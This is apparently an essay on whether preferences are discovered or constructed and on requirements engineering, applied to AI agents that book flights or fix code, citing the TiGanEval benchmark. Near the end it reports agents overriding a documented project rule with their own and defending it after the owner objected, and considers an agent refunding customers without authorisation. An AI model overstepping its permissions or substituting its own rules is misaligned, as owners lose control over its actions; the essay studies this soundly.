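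The same explanation also applies to choices that don't involve gambling. Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. When asked to choose between them, 74% chose the earlier payment. When asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept in place of each payment, 75% valued the later one more highly.

In the *prominence effect*, people who choose between options tend to go by the feature they consider most important, while people who fill in a number make more of a trade-off. In one problem, two road safety programmes differed in cost and in the number of lives they saved. Of the people asked to choose, 67% picked the more expensive programme, which saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled it in to make the programmes equally good. Someone who wrote that the more expensive programme would be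 as good as the cheaper one if it cost $40 million, when it actually cost $55 million, should have chosen the cheaper one. By this reasoning, only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives.

Part of the reason may be that the most important feature is easy to defend. Slovic describes an experiment in which people chose between cleaner air and a better computer and also put a cash value on each. Forty-one percent chose cleaner air but put a higher value on the computer. They may have chosen cleaner air because it seemed the nobler thing to want, and valued the computer more highly in cash because computers are normally bought and sold.

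*Query theory*, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed in 2007, describes what people may be thinking while they answer. People who have just been given a coffee mug typically want at least twice as much money for it as the mug is worth to people choosing between a mug and cash. According to query theory, both groups ask themselves the same questions in a different order. Owners first think of reasons to keep the mug and then of reasons to want the money, whereas choosers start with the money. Recalling one set of reasons makes the other harder to recall, so whichever comes first counts for more. By changing the order of the questions, the experimenters could eliminate the gap between owners and choosers, or produce a similar gap among people who had not been given a mug.

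This is probably the most troubling of the four mechanisms for an agent that talks to people. A designer can avoid asking for prices, but in any conversation one consideration has to come up before another.

Prices can be more reliable answers than choices. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences* reports 22 studies in which the surrounding options, the framing or the timing affected choices more than prices. In one study, only 43% of people chose three macarons in a week over two now, but 88% chose the three when both deliveries were about a year away. Among people who said what they would pay for each option, the share favouring three rose only from 76% to 88%. The proposed explanation is that a price question makes people think about what similar things cost elsewhere, which steadies their answers. This should work only when the options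 differ in ways that market prices reflect. Apartment prices, for example, reflect size but mostly not architectural style. Some well-known effects of context have also failed to replicate, according to the paper, so there may be fewer ways to move people's answers than it once seemed.

### How much is there before the question

In his 1991 article "Value elicitation: Is there anything in there?", the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of positions on how far people already have the preferences they are asked about. At one end, the *articulated values* position holds that people already have an answer to almost any question about what they want, and the elicitor's job is to ask clearly. At the other end, the *basic values* position holds that people have firm views on only a few general or familiar matters, and have to work out from them what they think about anything more specific.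 Positions in between hold that people may have stable but partial views that don't yet add up to an answer.

Fischhoff thought the right position depends on the topic. People are more likely to have articulated values when they are familiar with the matter, are personally affected by it, have heard others discuss it and have experienced the consequences. Choosing a breakfast cereal meets most of these conditions, while choosing between two treatments for a disease diagnosed last week meets few.

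An elicitor can misjudge how settled a person's view is. Treating a half-formed view as an articulated one yields a precise number that the person would abandon after five minutes' thought. A long guided discussion, on the other hand, may tire someone who already knows what they want, and might even talk them out of a settled opinion. According to *Measuring labile values*, a review of research on poorly formulated preferences, elicitors can also cause random error, systematic error or judgements that are too extreme.

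The constructive view has a strong version, in which people have no values or preferences until they are asked, and a moderate version, in which they have basic values but lack specific trade-offs. The strong version is hard to defend. Even the proof that preference reversals are inconsistent assumes that people prefer more money to less, and the mechanisms that construct preferences also depend on what people already want. For example, a large prize can't raise the price people put on a bet unless they already want to win.

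Few researchers seem to hold the strong version of this view. Slovic confines the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. In *Constructive consumer choice*, Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) call consumer choice "inherently constructive", but they claim only that consumers often lack well-defined preferences because their ability to process information is limited.

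The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson objected in 2008 that this kind of qualification had become a formality. Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, summarise his case and largely agree with it. Simonson argued that people have *inherent preferences*, stable tendencies that exist long before anyone tests them and may lie dormant until the right product appears. Players of the Nintendo Wii, for instance, took to its motion-sensitive controller although they had never used one before. He also argued that researchers had exaggerated construction by designing experiments to produce it. When an experimenter offers two bets with the same average value, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did, small influences can change which one people choose.

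That criticism seems right about how common reversals are, but it is weaker against the finding that they happen at all. An agent that books flights will also face choices between closely matched options.

Kivetz and colleagues add an argument from the *decoy effect*. Suppose the booking agent shows the traveller a third flight for $1,450 with a 3-hour layover. Flight B costs $1,400 and has a 2-hour layover, so the third flight is worse than B in both respects, but it is worse than the $900 flight A only in price. Adding such an option can make people more likely to choose B. The decoy can make B look good only if the traveller already prefers lower fares and shorter waits, so even this apparently clear case of construction depends on existing preferences.

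They also suggest a friendly amendment to Simonson's view. Nobody was born wanting a motion-sensitive controller. What people had was a disposition towards lifelike games, and they turned it into a preference for a particular device when they saw one. Similarly, a child who has never tasted chocolate may have a disposition towards sweet things. Tversky and Simonson had earlier written down a model that combines the two influences:

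value of an option = fixed value + *k* × effect of the other options on offer

If *k* is zero, the person has ordinary stable preferences, and the larger *k* is, the more the context matters. Asking how large *k* is for a given person and decision is much more useful than asking whether preferences are constructed. But it is hard to separate stable preferences from the effect of context in any single choice. For example, Simonson was instantly attracted to a pillow in a shop and took this as a sign that a dormant preference had become active. Kivetz and colleagues point out that something in the shop could also have caused the attraction without his noticing.

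With that amendment, Simonson's position is close to the moderate version of construction. In both, the traveller can have a lasting dislike of waiting in airports. They differ over how far the rate at which the traveller would trade waiting for money is also settled before anyone asks.

### A building code for questions

Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic argued in 1993 that if the elicitor helps to make the answer, trying not to influence it isn't enough. They were writing about surveys that ask people what they would pay to protect a wetland or clean up a river, when most people have never bought anything of the kind. They wanted survey designers to act as architects, who help people build a value they can defend, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. Designers would break the decision into its separate aims, ask people how much each one matters and combine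 the answers.

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, extended the comparison by calling for a "building code". A building code rules out some ways of building that are known to fail, but leaves the design to the architect. Likewise, Payne and colleagues describe faults that can occur while people construct a preference and offer guidelines for reducing them. Given the mechanisms above, a sensible code for the booking agent might require it to mention both fare and layover before asking for a decision, vary which comes first, and check a price against a choice.

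Payne and colleagues also say that the code should depend on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict which flight people will buy on a website should reproduce the website, including any decoys and misleading layouts, because those will affect the purchase. Someone helping a traveller to decide well should try to remove those features, so the same question can be good for forecasting and bad for advice.

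It is hard to tell whether the code has worked, because a constructed preference has no earlier preference to compare it with. Slovic proposes judging the process, which should be transparent, logical and free of arbitrariness. He accepts that people might reach quite different conclusions by equally legitimate routes. So a good code can exclude a value of *w* that depends on an irrelevant number in the question, but it may still allow several values.

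It also leaves the elicitor with considerable influence. Slovic discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument about doctors who try to protect a patient's autonomy by explaining the options and then letting the patient decide. If the doctor's explanation helps to form the patient's preference, the doctor still shares responsibility for the decision. MacLean offered no simple rule, but he advised doctors to be aware of their part in the process, avoid dominating it and spend more time talking with the patient than they usually do.

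### How a question could set *w*

Suppose the traveller has never put a price on waiting. They know they would rather wait less, and any figure from $25 to $65 an hour sounds reasonable to them. The agent asks, "Would you pay $10 to avoid an hour's layover?" The traveller says yes, thinks about higher figures and stops at the first one that sounds reasonable, which is $25. If the agent had started at $100, the traveller would have worked downward and stopped at $65. With the formula from the flight example, the results are:

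| Figure in the question | Resulting *w* | Total cost of A | Total cost of B | Agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $25 | $1,250 | $1,450 | A |
| $100 | $65 | $1,810 | $1,530 | B |

The agent has followed the traveller's own answer in both cases, and the traveller may be satisfied with either ticket. If the agent saves the answer for future trips, it will go on choosing flights for years based on a number that it supplied itself.

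Leaving out the opening figure helps only a little. If asked "What is an hour of waiting worth to you, in dollars?", the traveller may start from their hourly wage, which has little to do with how unpleasant an airport is at four in the morning. Or they may say "$100" because they hate airports. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* that the dollar answers people give in surveys about public issues are better understood as expressions of attitude than as economic preferences. If the traveller's "$100" also expresses an attitude, the agent shouldn't conclude that the traveller would pay $1,200 to avoid twelve hours of waiting.

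The traveller can even produce a preference reversal with the two flights. Suppose the agent asks what fare would make flight B exactly as good as flight A, and the traveller says $1,260. That is $360 more than A for 12 fewer hours, so *w* is $30 and the agent should buy A. But when the agent shows both flights and asks for a choice, the traveller picks B, which implies a *w* above about $42. Scale compatibility would explain the low figure, since a question about fares draws attention to fares. The prominence effect would explain the choice, if the traveller cares most about arriving rested.

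Asking the fare question ten more times would only make the agent more confident of $30. It would learn more by asking in different ways and checking whether the answers fall on the same side of the break-even point. If they range from $45 to $90, the agent can buy B without a more exact estimate of *w*. If they range from $25 to $65, as they do here, another question about dollars is unlikely to settle which flight to buy, and the agent would do better to ask what the traveller has to do after landing.

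## The view that requirements lie in the task as well as in the client's mind

Suppose the traveller's Monday meeting in Washington starts at nine and flight A lands at eleven. They may ask for the cheapest fare without checking the arrival time, and so miss the conflict. Asking about their preferences more carefully wouldn't help much, because the missing information is in the timetable.

Requirements engineers run into this problem constantly, and they have a way of writing it down that shows where a plan has gone wrong.

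### From a wish to a working lift

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, places requirements in the "environment", the part of the world where people will see and judge a machine's effects. A customer who buys a lift control system wants the lift to come when someone presses the button. The customer can describe this in terms of lifts and floors, without mentioning a computer. But the computer can only switch a motor on and off and read some sensors, so the result depends on how the rest of the lift behaves.

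In Jackson's example, a sensor comes on when the rising lift is 8.25 inches below a floor, and the lift rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that switches off the motor as soon as the sensor comes on therefore leaves the lift a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is fine. If worn brakes let the lift rise 12 inches instead, the same program leaves it 3.75 inches too high, and passengers trip on the way out, even though the program still meets its specification.

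In their joint 1997 paper, Zave and Jackson turned this idea into a formal test. Let R be the requirements, S the specification, and K the domain knowledge about the environment. The engineer has to show that

K, S ⊢ R

where the symbol ⊢ means that R can be proved from K and S together. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, quotes the full list of conditions. The customer must accept R as expressing everything they want from the project, and someone must check that K is true. S must not constrain the environment, refer to the future or mention events in which the machine takes no part. K and S must also be consistent with each other. This last condition is necessary because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so a specification that contradicted itself would otherwise pass.

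The customer can settle the requirements (R) by approving them, but the assumptions about the domain (K) must be checked against the world. If those assumptions are wrong, the system can fail even when the customer is right about what they want and the software matches its specification.

### A retry that charges twice

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner tells an AI agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". However, the logs show that when a payment times out, the shop has usually already charged the customer, and only the reply has gone missing.

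In Zave and Jackson's terms, the owner's plan is:

- **R:** The customer pays exactly once for each order.
- **S:** If no reply arrives in time, send the payment again.
- **K:** A payment that times out has not gone through.

The plan would work if K were true and a retry eventually succeeded. K is false, so the proof fails, even though nothing is wrong with R and the agent can implement S perfectly.

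Suppose the shop takes 1,000 orders a day, 50 of them time out, and 45 of those 50 payments have already gone through. Suppose also that every retry succeeds.

| After a timeout, the shop | Customers who pay once | Pay twice | Never pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing | 995 | 0 | 5 |
| sends the payment again | 955 | 45 | 0 |
| checks for the payment, and resends it only if it is missing | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

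With these numbers, the retry module recovers five lost payments and charges 45 people twice.

Checking first also assumes that the records are up to date when the shop looks. If a payment takes a minute to appear and the shop checks after ten seconds, the double charges return. If the shop could neither find out whether a payment had gone through nor block a duplicate, no retry program could guarantee R. Jackson describes a similar case, in which a customer wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment can't distinguish between passengers, so meeting this requirement would take different equipment as well as different software.

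If the agent had asked the owner whether customers should pay only once, the owner would have said yes. If it had asked whether timed-out payments had failed, the owner would probably have said yes again, and been wrong. The owner's preference about double charging is presumably quite stable, so neither of the views in the previous two sections explains the failure. It is still slightly misleading to say that the requirement lies in the task, because the need to check before retrying follows from both the owner's wish to charge once and a fact about the task, that a payment can go through even when the reply is lost.

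The facts can also change. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which applies the scheme to machine-learning systems, warns that failures often arise because domain assumptions are incomplete or false, or because they change over time. Jackson adds that K has to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is running. Retries, for example, would send more traffic to a payment service that may already be overloaded, so the new module could make timeouts more frequent than they were in the old logs.

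### "I'll know it when I see it"

Sometimes the client has the missing information but can't put it into words. Engineers call this *tacit knowledge*. A buyer who has ordered laboratory chemicals for ten years may spot a suspicious order at once but be unable to list the signs. *Risk reduction through prototyping*, a chapter of the textbook *Software Requirements*, opens with a client who can't describe what she needs from a chemical tracking system but expects to recognise it. The complaint is common enough to have an acronym, IKIWISI ("I'll know it when I see it"), which Boehm (2000) used in the title of *Requirements that Handle IKIWISI, COTS, and Rapid Change*.

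The usual response is to build a rough prototype for the client to criticise. Many people can't picture a system from a written description but notice quickly when a screen doesn't suit the way they work. A prototype is much cheaper to change than a finished system, so a wrong guess does less harm.

Prototypes are good at finding problems that the client can see. A mock-up of the shop's new checkout might show that the owner hates the wording of the error message. It probably wouldn't reveal the double charges, because a test payment in a demonstration would go through normally, and the duplicates would appear later on customers' card statements. The engineer has to read the logs or test the module on realistic failures to find them.

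A client who sees a prototype and says "that's the one" may have recognised something they wanted all along, or may have formed the preference on seeing it. Engineers can similarly influence what a client wants when they make vague wishes precise. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) advises analysts to replace statements such as "the system must be fast" with measurable requirements that the client accepts. A two-second limit is easy to test, but the client may never have had two seconds in mind, and three might have been fine.

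### Are most requirements just design decisions?

Ralph (2013), in *The Illusion of Requirements in Software Development*, argues that much of what engineers call requirements is actually goals, wishes and design decisions. Ralph had observed or taken part in at least three projects that produced no meaningful requirements.

Ralph defines a requirement as a feature that a design must have in order to achieve a goal. To find the requirements, list all the designs that would achieve the goal and keep only the features they share. If F₁ is the set of features of the first design, F₂ that of the second, and so on, the requirements are

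F₁ ∩ F₂ ∩ … ∩ Fₙ

A website that sells cameras may need a shopping cart, for example, but it doesn't need the shop's name in bold.

This set may be empty. A company that wants to reduce its employees' working hours could buy better tools or hire more people, and the two solutions may have no features in common. Even when all the known designs share a feature, someone may think of another design that lacks it, so nobody can be sure that the feature is necessary. Ralph imagines a company that writes detailed requirements for an antivirus system, and then someone asks why it doesn't switch to Mac OS or Linux. The "requirements" turn out to be features of one solution.

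Ralph thinks that calling something a requirement does harm because people stop looking for alternatives to it. *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (2019) later reported experiments in which the wording did affect designs. *The Dangerous Dogmas of Software Engineering* (2018) makes the stronger claim that research on creativity shows most "requirements" to be design decisions.

Ralph concedes that a feature may make success more likely without being strictly necessary. Ralph also accepts that a credible insider who says the board will reject anything that doesn't work on an iPhone may be enough to justify a requirement. But Ralph rejects "conditional requirements", such as "given that this is a website, it must comply with HTML5", because almost any design decision could be rewritten in that form, and the word "requirement" would stop meaning anything.

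The payment case supports much of this. The owner's request to "add a retry module" is a design decision, since the shop could instead lengthen the timeout or look up the missing reply. An agent that treats this solution as a need will build the wrong thing.

The best reply to Ralph uses Jackson's older definition. Ralph defines a requirement as a feature of the thing being built, while Jackson defines it as a condition in the world that people can state without mentioning that thing. "Employees work no more than 40 hours a week" can be true whether the company buys tools or hires people. Ralph would call this a goal, but it is a requirement on Jackson's definition. The two solutions' lack of shared features then shows only that the company shouldn't have written its requirements as features.

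This reply answers the claim that there may be no requirements, but not the whole argument. Ralph says the challenges don't depend on that particular definition, and a version of them does still apply. Shorter hours may only be a means of reducing burnout, which a better manager might also achieve. Some shop owners might accept a double charge if the refund arrived within a minute. Someone has to decide which condition really matters, and they can't do so from the facts alone. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025) insists that requirements "can and must be engineered", but it also calls it an illusion that good engineering is enough to produce a complete set. Ralph seems right about many requirements documents, but that isn't a good reason to give up the idea of a requirement.

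### How much do first instructions leave out?

Liu and colleagues looked for these gaps in a random sample of 100 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between programmers and AI coding agents. Users sent an average of about 17 messages per session. Human annotators judged that 56% of the first instructions left out requirements that later proved necessary. They also judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions.

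In the second figure, "inferred" means inferred from everything that happened before the user stated the requirement, including errors and results from the agent's own work, so the agent couldn't necessarily have known at the start. The annotators also knew how each session turned out, which can make a requirement look more obvious than it was. Some later requirements may have been new wishes rather than omissions from the first request. Even so, roughly half of the additions appear to have been avoidable, and the other half had to come from the user.

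Liu and colleagues built TiGanEval to measure how well agents make such inferences. It has 64 tasks, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research, each with five requirements that a program can check. AI agents adapted the tasks from fully specified ones, and human experts reviewed every task. The first instruction usually covers one or none of the requirements, and never more than two. The agent can work out the rest from the code, the records or experiments. Some instructions also contain a mistaken idea about how to solve the problem.

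One task requires a nightly check of a company's computer settings. The owner explains that the old check raised false alarms when machines reported their settings in a different order. Records of earlier runs show that a problem lasting several nights should appear as one entry instead of a new entry each night, though the owner doesn't mention this.

An AI model plays the owner. It answers questions from what the owner knows, and when a delivery fails, it describes a problem the owner would have noticed, such as duplicate entries. The agent can submit its work up to four times.

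The experiment has three conditions:

- **Literal:** The agent gets the incomplete instruction and must treat it as the whole specification.
- **Partial:** The agent gets the same instruction but is told that the owner's messages are evidence, and that the owner may be wrong about causes.
- **Full:** The agent gets the same prompt as in the partial condition, but the instruction states all five requirements. It can submit only once.

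The partial and full conditions differ in what the owner knows and says, so comparing them shows how much the missing requirements cost. Comparing literal with partial shows the effect of allowing the agent to infer. These are the percentages of tasks in which four of the models met all five requirements:

| Model | Literal, first try | Partial, first try | Partial, within four tries | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
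| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 64.1 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 75.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 81.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 78.1 |

The eight strongest of the twelve models tested succeeded on the first try 53 to 67 percentage points less often with the partial instruction than with the full one. They could mostly do the work when told what it involved.

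The size of the drop partly reflects the scoring. An agent that met each requirement half the time, independently of the others, would complete only one task in 32. The drop is still large when measured by the share of individual requirements met, at about 23 to 43 points for the same models.

Telling agents to treat the instruction as evidence raised the share of requirements met on the first try by 15.7 to 34.1 percentage points over the literal condition. The share of tasks fully completed rose less, by about 1.5 to 19 points. The literal prompt is an unusually strict baseline, because it forbids the agent to infer further requirements even when its own experiments reveal a problem. No condition used an ordinary prompt, so we can't tell from these results how much this advice would help an agent already free to use its judgement.

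Feedback helped, but often less than one might expect. After the owner reported a problem, the agents met the underlying requirement in the next submission 45% of the time and in the one after that another 15%. They missed the remaining 40% in both submissions, although the same models met 84% of those requirements when the full instruction stated them. The owner had described one symptom, and the agents often fixed it without finding the general rule. A separate planning phase didn't increase the number of completed tasks for any of the three models tested with it.

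Liu and colleagues then examined 100 failed attempts from the partial condition. In 21, the agent's own test showed the violation, but the agent never corrected it. In another 10, the agent followed the owner's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted it. Agents also did worse on the research tasks, where breaking an unstated rule about controls or budgets doesn't usually make a program fail. The evidence was available in all these tasks, but it was harder to use than it might seem to a reader who knows the answer.

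### Finding unstated needs in interviews

TiGanEval guarantees that there is something to find. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) tackles a less controlled version of the problem at eSentire, a cybersecurity company. Its system, LENS, gives a language model an interview transcript and has it list the requirements people stated. The model then gets a description of the company's software tools and suggests requirements nobody mentioned.

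In one interview, a participant asked for a single place to see how analysts were performing. LENS also suggested software to prepare notes for one-to-one meetings and software to transcribe analysts' calls and check their quality.

At its best setting, LENS found all the stated requirements in twelve interviews of about an hour each, but 27% of the items on its list weren't stated requirements. Most of these errors occurred because LENS treated people's mentions of doing something by hand as requests to automate it. It also produced 104 unstated requirements. Two company experts, neither of them an author, rated an average of 75% of these as likely to save time. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). One expert expected large savings from 57% of the suggestions and the other from 27%.

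These results suggest that a language model can produce useful ideas from an interview, but calling them "requirements" overstates what they are. Sivakumar and colleagues define a latent requirement as a plausible opportunity to introduce software, which is a much weaker standard than Jackson's or Ralph's. The experts judged whether an idea would save a company time, but many time-saving ideas aren't necessary. Some suggestions also relied on data that might not be available or on tools that couldn't do the job.

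Saving time isn't the only consideration either. Automatic checks on recorded calls might save a team leader an hour a month but still be unwelcome to the analysts on them. Sivakumar and colleagues say that inferred requirements need review by the people concerned, and that a better definition would also include whether they are ethical, lawful and acceptable.

### Facts, taste and permission

A rough test for whether a requirement lies in the task is whether someone could show, without asking the client, that the work had failed. A card statement with two charges for one order would show this, as would a flight that lands after the meeting. But someone would have to ask the client to find out whether a checkout button was the wrong shade of green. If both flights arrive in time, the agent can't tell from the timetable whether twelve fewer hours of waiting are worth an extra $500, so it must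 again estimate *w*.

Many tasks raise both kinds of question. The shop's logs can show that a retry would charge customers twice, but they can't determine what the customer should see while the shop checks the payment. Some of TiGanEval's requirements fall near the boundary between the two. In the nightly check, deleting a baseline (the saved list of expected settings) must also delete its records. An agent can infer this rule from the project's earlier runs, but another owner might reasonably want to keep the records for an audit, so the rule isn't a condition of success for everyone.

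An agent may correctly infer what a task requires and still lack permission to do it. Suppose the agent finds in the shop's logs that 200 people paid for orders they never received. Refunding them might be the right thing to do, but the owner asked for a change to the checkout and didn't authorise the agent to send out money. TiGanEval provides little information about the risk of agents acting without permission, because it scores only the five requirements. An agent isn't penalised for unrequested work as long as those requirements are still met.

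Agents can also be confidently wrong about what they infer. In 25 of the 100 failed attempts that Liu and colleagues examined, the agent replaced a documented project rule with its own and kept defending it after the owner returned the work. A fixed limit on what the agent may change would contain some of these mistakes, and a note listing its inferences would make them easier to catch.

The booking agent might see the nine o'clock meeting in the traveller's calendar and buy flight B for $500 more. But if the meeting has become a video call and nobody has updated the calendar, the agent will have spent the extra money because of a false K. Before buying either ticket, it would be safer to tell the traveller that flight A lands at eleven.

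## Do stable preferences lie beneath changing answers?

Suppose the traveller values an hour of waiting at $30 in March and $55 in May. We can't tell from these two answers whether the traveller estimated one underlying *w* imprecisely or constructed a new value each time.

The discovery and construction views differ more clearly about what should happen when people answer the same question repeatedly, see the results of their answers, or try the options themselves.

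| | If people discover preferences | If people construct preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition without feedback | Answers scatter around a fixed value | Answers may settle because people repeat what they said first |
| Feedback | Costly mistakes disappear, and different ways of asking begin to agree | People may adopt whatever figures the feedback contains |
| Experience of the options | Answers approach the person's own value, wherever they started | Answers may go on depending on where they started |
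| Groups that see different irrelevant numbers | The groups end up with the same average | The groups may stay apart or drift further apart |

The repeated "may" in the right-hand column reflects a weakness of the construction view. The view is hard to refute because it allows the effect of an irrelevant number either to last or to fade. The discovery view makes predictions that are easier to refute, and experimenters have mostly tested those.

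### Making inconsistency expensive

The quickest way to stop preference reversals is to make people lose money on them. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes a 1990 experiment in which Chu and Chu took people whose choices between bets conflicted with the prices they put on them, and led them through a cycle of losing trades. People soon gave answers that nobody could exploit, and they did the same with new bets. Cherry, Crocker and Shogren later found that this learning carried over to hypothetical questions about experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear.

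This result may support discovery less than it appears to, because Cherry and Shogren got similar results in a follow-up by telling people about money pumps through made-up examples, without taking any money from them. A story about someone else's losses seems unlikely to reveal to people how much they like a bet. They may have learned a rule instead, such as "don't put a high price on a long shot", since the main change was that they lowered their prices for long shots.

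Loomes and colleagues also point out that ordinary shoppers rarely meet a money pump outside a confidence trick. A more realistic test is a market in which people trade, see the price and try again. Cox and Grether ran one in 1996, using repeated auctions, and reversals became less lopsided and somewhat rarer. But the prices people asked for also followed the market prices from earlier rounds, which might also explain the change.

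### How a market price can shape a valuation

Suppose five people each own a lottery ticket and five others want to buy one. In a second-price selling auction, the person with the lowest asking price sells and receives the second-lowest asking price. In a second-price buying auction, the highest bidder buys and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose also that after each round, everyone moves their own asking price or bid halfway towards the price they have just seen, only because they saw it.

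| | First round | Market price | Second round | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking prices | £3, £4, £5, £6, £7 | £4 | £3.50, £4, £4.50, £5, £5.50 | falls from £5 to £4.50 |
| Bids | £1, £2, £3, £4, £5 | £4 | £2.50, £3, £3.50, £4, £4.50 | rises from £3 to £3.50 |

The gap between buyers and sellers has halved, from £2 to £1, although nobody here has learned anything about lottery tickets. The gap would also narrow if experience were correcting their mistakes. Loomes and colleagues call this effect of market prices on valuations *shaping*. It can also make reversals rarer. People have a wider range of plausible prices for a long shot than for a safer bet, so a low market price reduces their valuation of the long shot more.

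Knetsch, Tang and Thaler produced the clearest sign of shaping by changing the auction rule. In ten-person second-price auctions for coffee mugs, bids rose and asking prices fell over the rounds. When the ninth price set the market price instead, bids fell and asking prices rose. If people were discovering what a mug was worth to them, changing the rule shouldn't have reversed these trends.

Loomes and colleagues designed an experiment to limit this problem. They gave 175 students a long shot with a 19% chance of £18 and a safer bet with an 81% chance of £4. The students traded each bet in groups of five or seven, once as buyers and once as sellers, for six rounds each time. The median bid or asking price set the market price, so if students moved their bids or asking prices towards it, the average wouldn't shift in a predictable direction. At the end, each student chose between the two bets.

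The gap between buying and selling prices shrank, and by the sixth round the market prices no longer differed significantly. Reversals were much more persistent:

| Students who | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| chose the safer bet but asked more for the long shot | 49 | 42 |
| chose the long shot but asked more for the safer bet | 10 | 19 |
| chose the safer bet but bid more for the long shot | 39 | 41 |
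| chose the long shot but bid more for the safer bet | 10 | 12 |

Selling reversals became less lopsided, though their total rose slightly, from 59 to 61. Buying reversals hardly changed. The same experience with the same bets therefore reduced one inconsistency but had little effect on the other, which casts some doubt on the idea that markets generally bring out people's true preferences.

Defenders of discovery can reasonably reply that a market corrects only the mistakes that lose traders money. Suppose someone bids £5 for a bet that is really worth £3 to them. If the market price is £4, they buy at a loss and have a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £2, they still make a gain, and if it is £6, they don't buy, so the mistake costs them nothing in either case. The sharper prediction is therefore about market prices, which depend on the traders whose bids are close to the margin.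 In the selling markets, the long shot's price fell from 1.62 to 1.27 times the safer bet's. In the buying markets, the ratio began and ended at 1.27. There were too few groups to test reversals in market prices properly, so this version of the discovery hypothesis remains possible but doesn't have much support.

### Thirty-two markets for vinegar

People's valuations in a market often converge. Both views can explain this, since people may be making fewer random errors or copying the price. To tell which, an experimenter needs several markets with the same mix of people. These markets should start and end with similar averages if people are discovering their own values, but each may settle on a different average if prices are shaping those values.

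Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, tested whether stable preferences lie beneath changing answers, using a drink made of equal parts vinegar and Lucozade, a British soft drink. Two hundred students each drank a 30 ml sample, so they knew how it tasted. Tufano randomly assigned them to 32 markets and asked what they would need to be paid to drink another 60 ml. In each of six rounds, the median asking price became the market price. Anyone who had asked for less drank the mixture on the spot and was paid that price.

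In the first round, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in asking prices, close to the roughly 16% that random assignment alone would produce with this many people and markets. By the sixth round, they accounted for 57%. Asking prices had converged within each market and diverged between markets, as shaping predicts.

The drink had no familiar shop price, and nobody could resell it. A student might still have treated the market price as a clue to how unpleasant a larger dose would be, or tried to bargain for more, although the instructions explained that this wouldn't work. Neither seems likely to explain so large a change. For an odd product that people have barely tried, a good part of the valuation seems to have come from the market.

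### Mistakes when the preference is certain

A changed answer does not necessarily mean there was no preference. In the fictional-fruit game of Delaney and colleagues, the screen displayed the value of every fruit the player had tried. Even so, in 21% of choices, players bought something they had already tried when a better option they had also tried was available. Nearly two-thirds of these mistakes involved a difference of less than ten points, and the mistakes became rarer with practice.

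So players can be fairly inconsistent even when their preference is printed on the screen. Incomplete discovery also reduced their earnings only slightly. After 20 rounds, only half had tried everything, and three-quarters had tried nothing new in the last five rounds, but the players were still earning about 95% of the maximum.

### Can a random number set a price?

The most striking evidence against stable preferences is that numbers unrelated to a good can change how people value it. In *coherent arbitrariness*, a person's first valuation depends on an arbitrary number, but their later valuations are consistent with the first. For example, a traveller who happens to start at $25 an hour would pay more to avoid a four-hour layover than a two-hour one, and so would a traveller who happens to start at $65. Either traveller's answers, taken alone, would seem to come from a stable preference.

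Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, reported six experiments of this kind. In the best known, people said whether they would buy various products at a price made from the last two digits of their social security number, then named the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered 2.2 to 3 times as much as those in the bottom fifth. Other experiments used annoying sounds instead of products. In one, people bid for payment to listen to a sound, and the effect of the first number persisted through the auction. Ariely and colleagues concluded that an orderly demand curve needn't reveal what consumers truly prefer.

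The result has been difficult to repeat. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found very weak effects for common goods and none for lotteries. In a larger experiment in Amsterdam, 316 people rolled a ten-sided die twice to make a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then gave their lowest selling price. The half with higher rolls asked for €6.07 on average, and the half with lower rolls €5.79. The difference was not statistically significant, although the sample was nearly six times the size of that in the original product experiment.

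The table compares these results, with each sample divided into people who saw higher numbers and people who saw lower ones.

| Experiment | People | Obviously random number? | Valuation in the high group ÷ low group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, ordinary products | 55 | No | 1.71 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, common goods | about 79 per version | Yes | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, lotteries | 108 | Yes | 0.96 |
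| Amsterdam, wine | 316 | Yes | 1.05 |

In an earlier study, about a third of participants thought a social security number was informative, though it may seem as meaningless as a die roll. People who see a price in an experiment may reasonably wonder whether the experimenter chose it for a reason. The Amsterdam participants had just rolled the number themselves, so they couldn't think the experimenter had chosen it.

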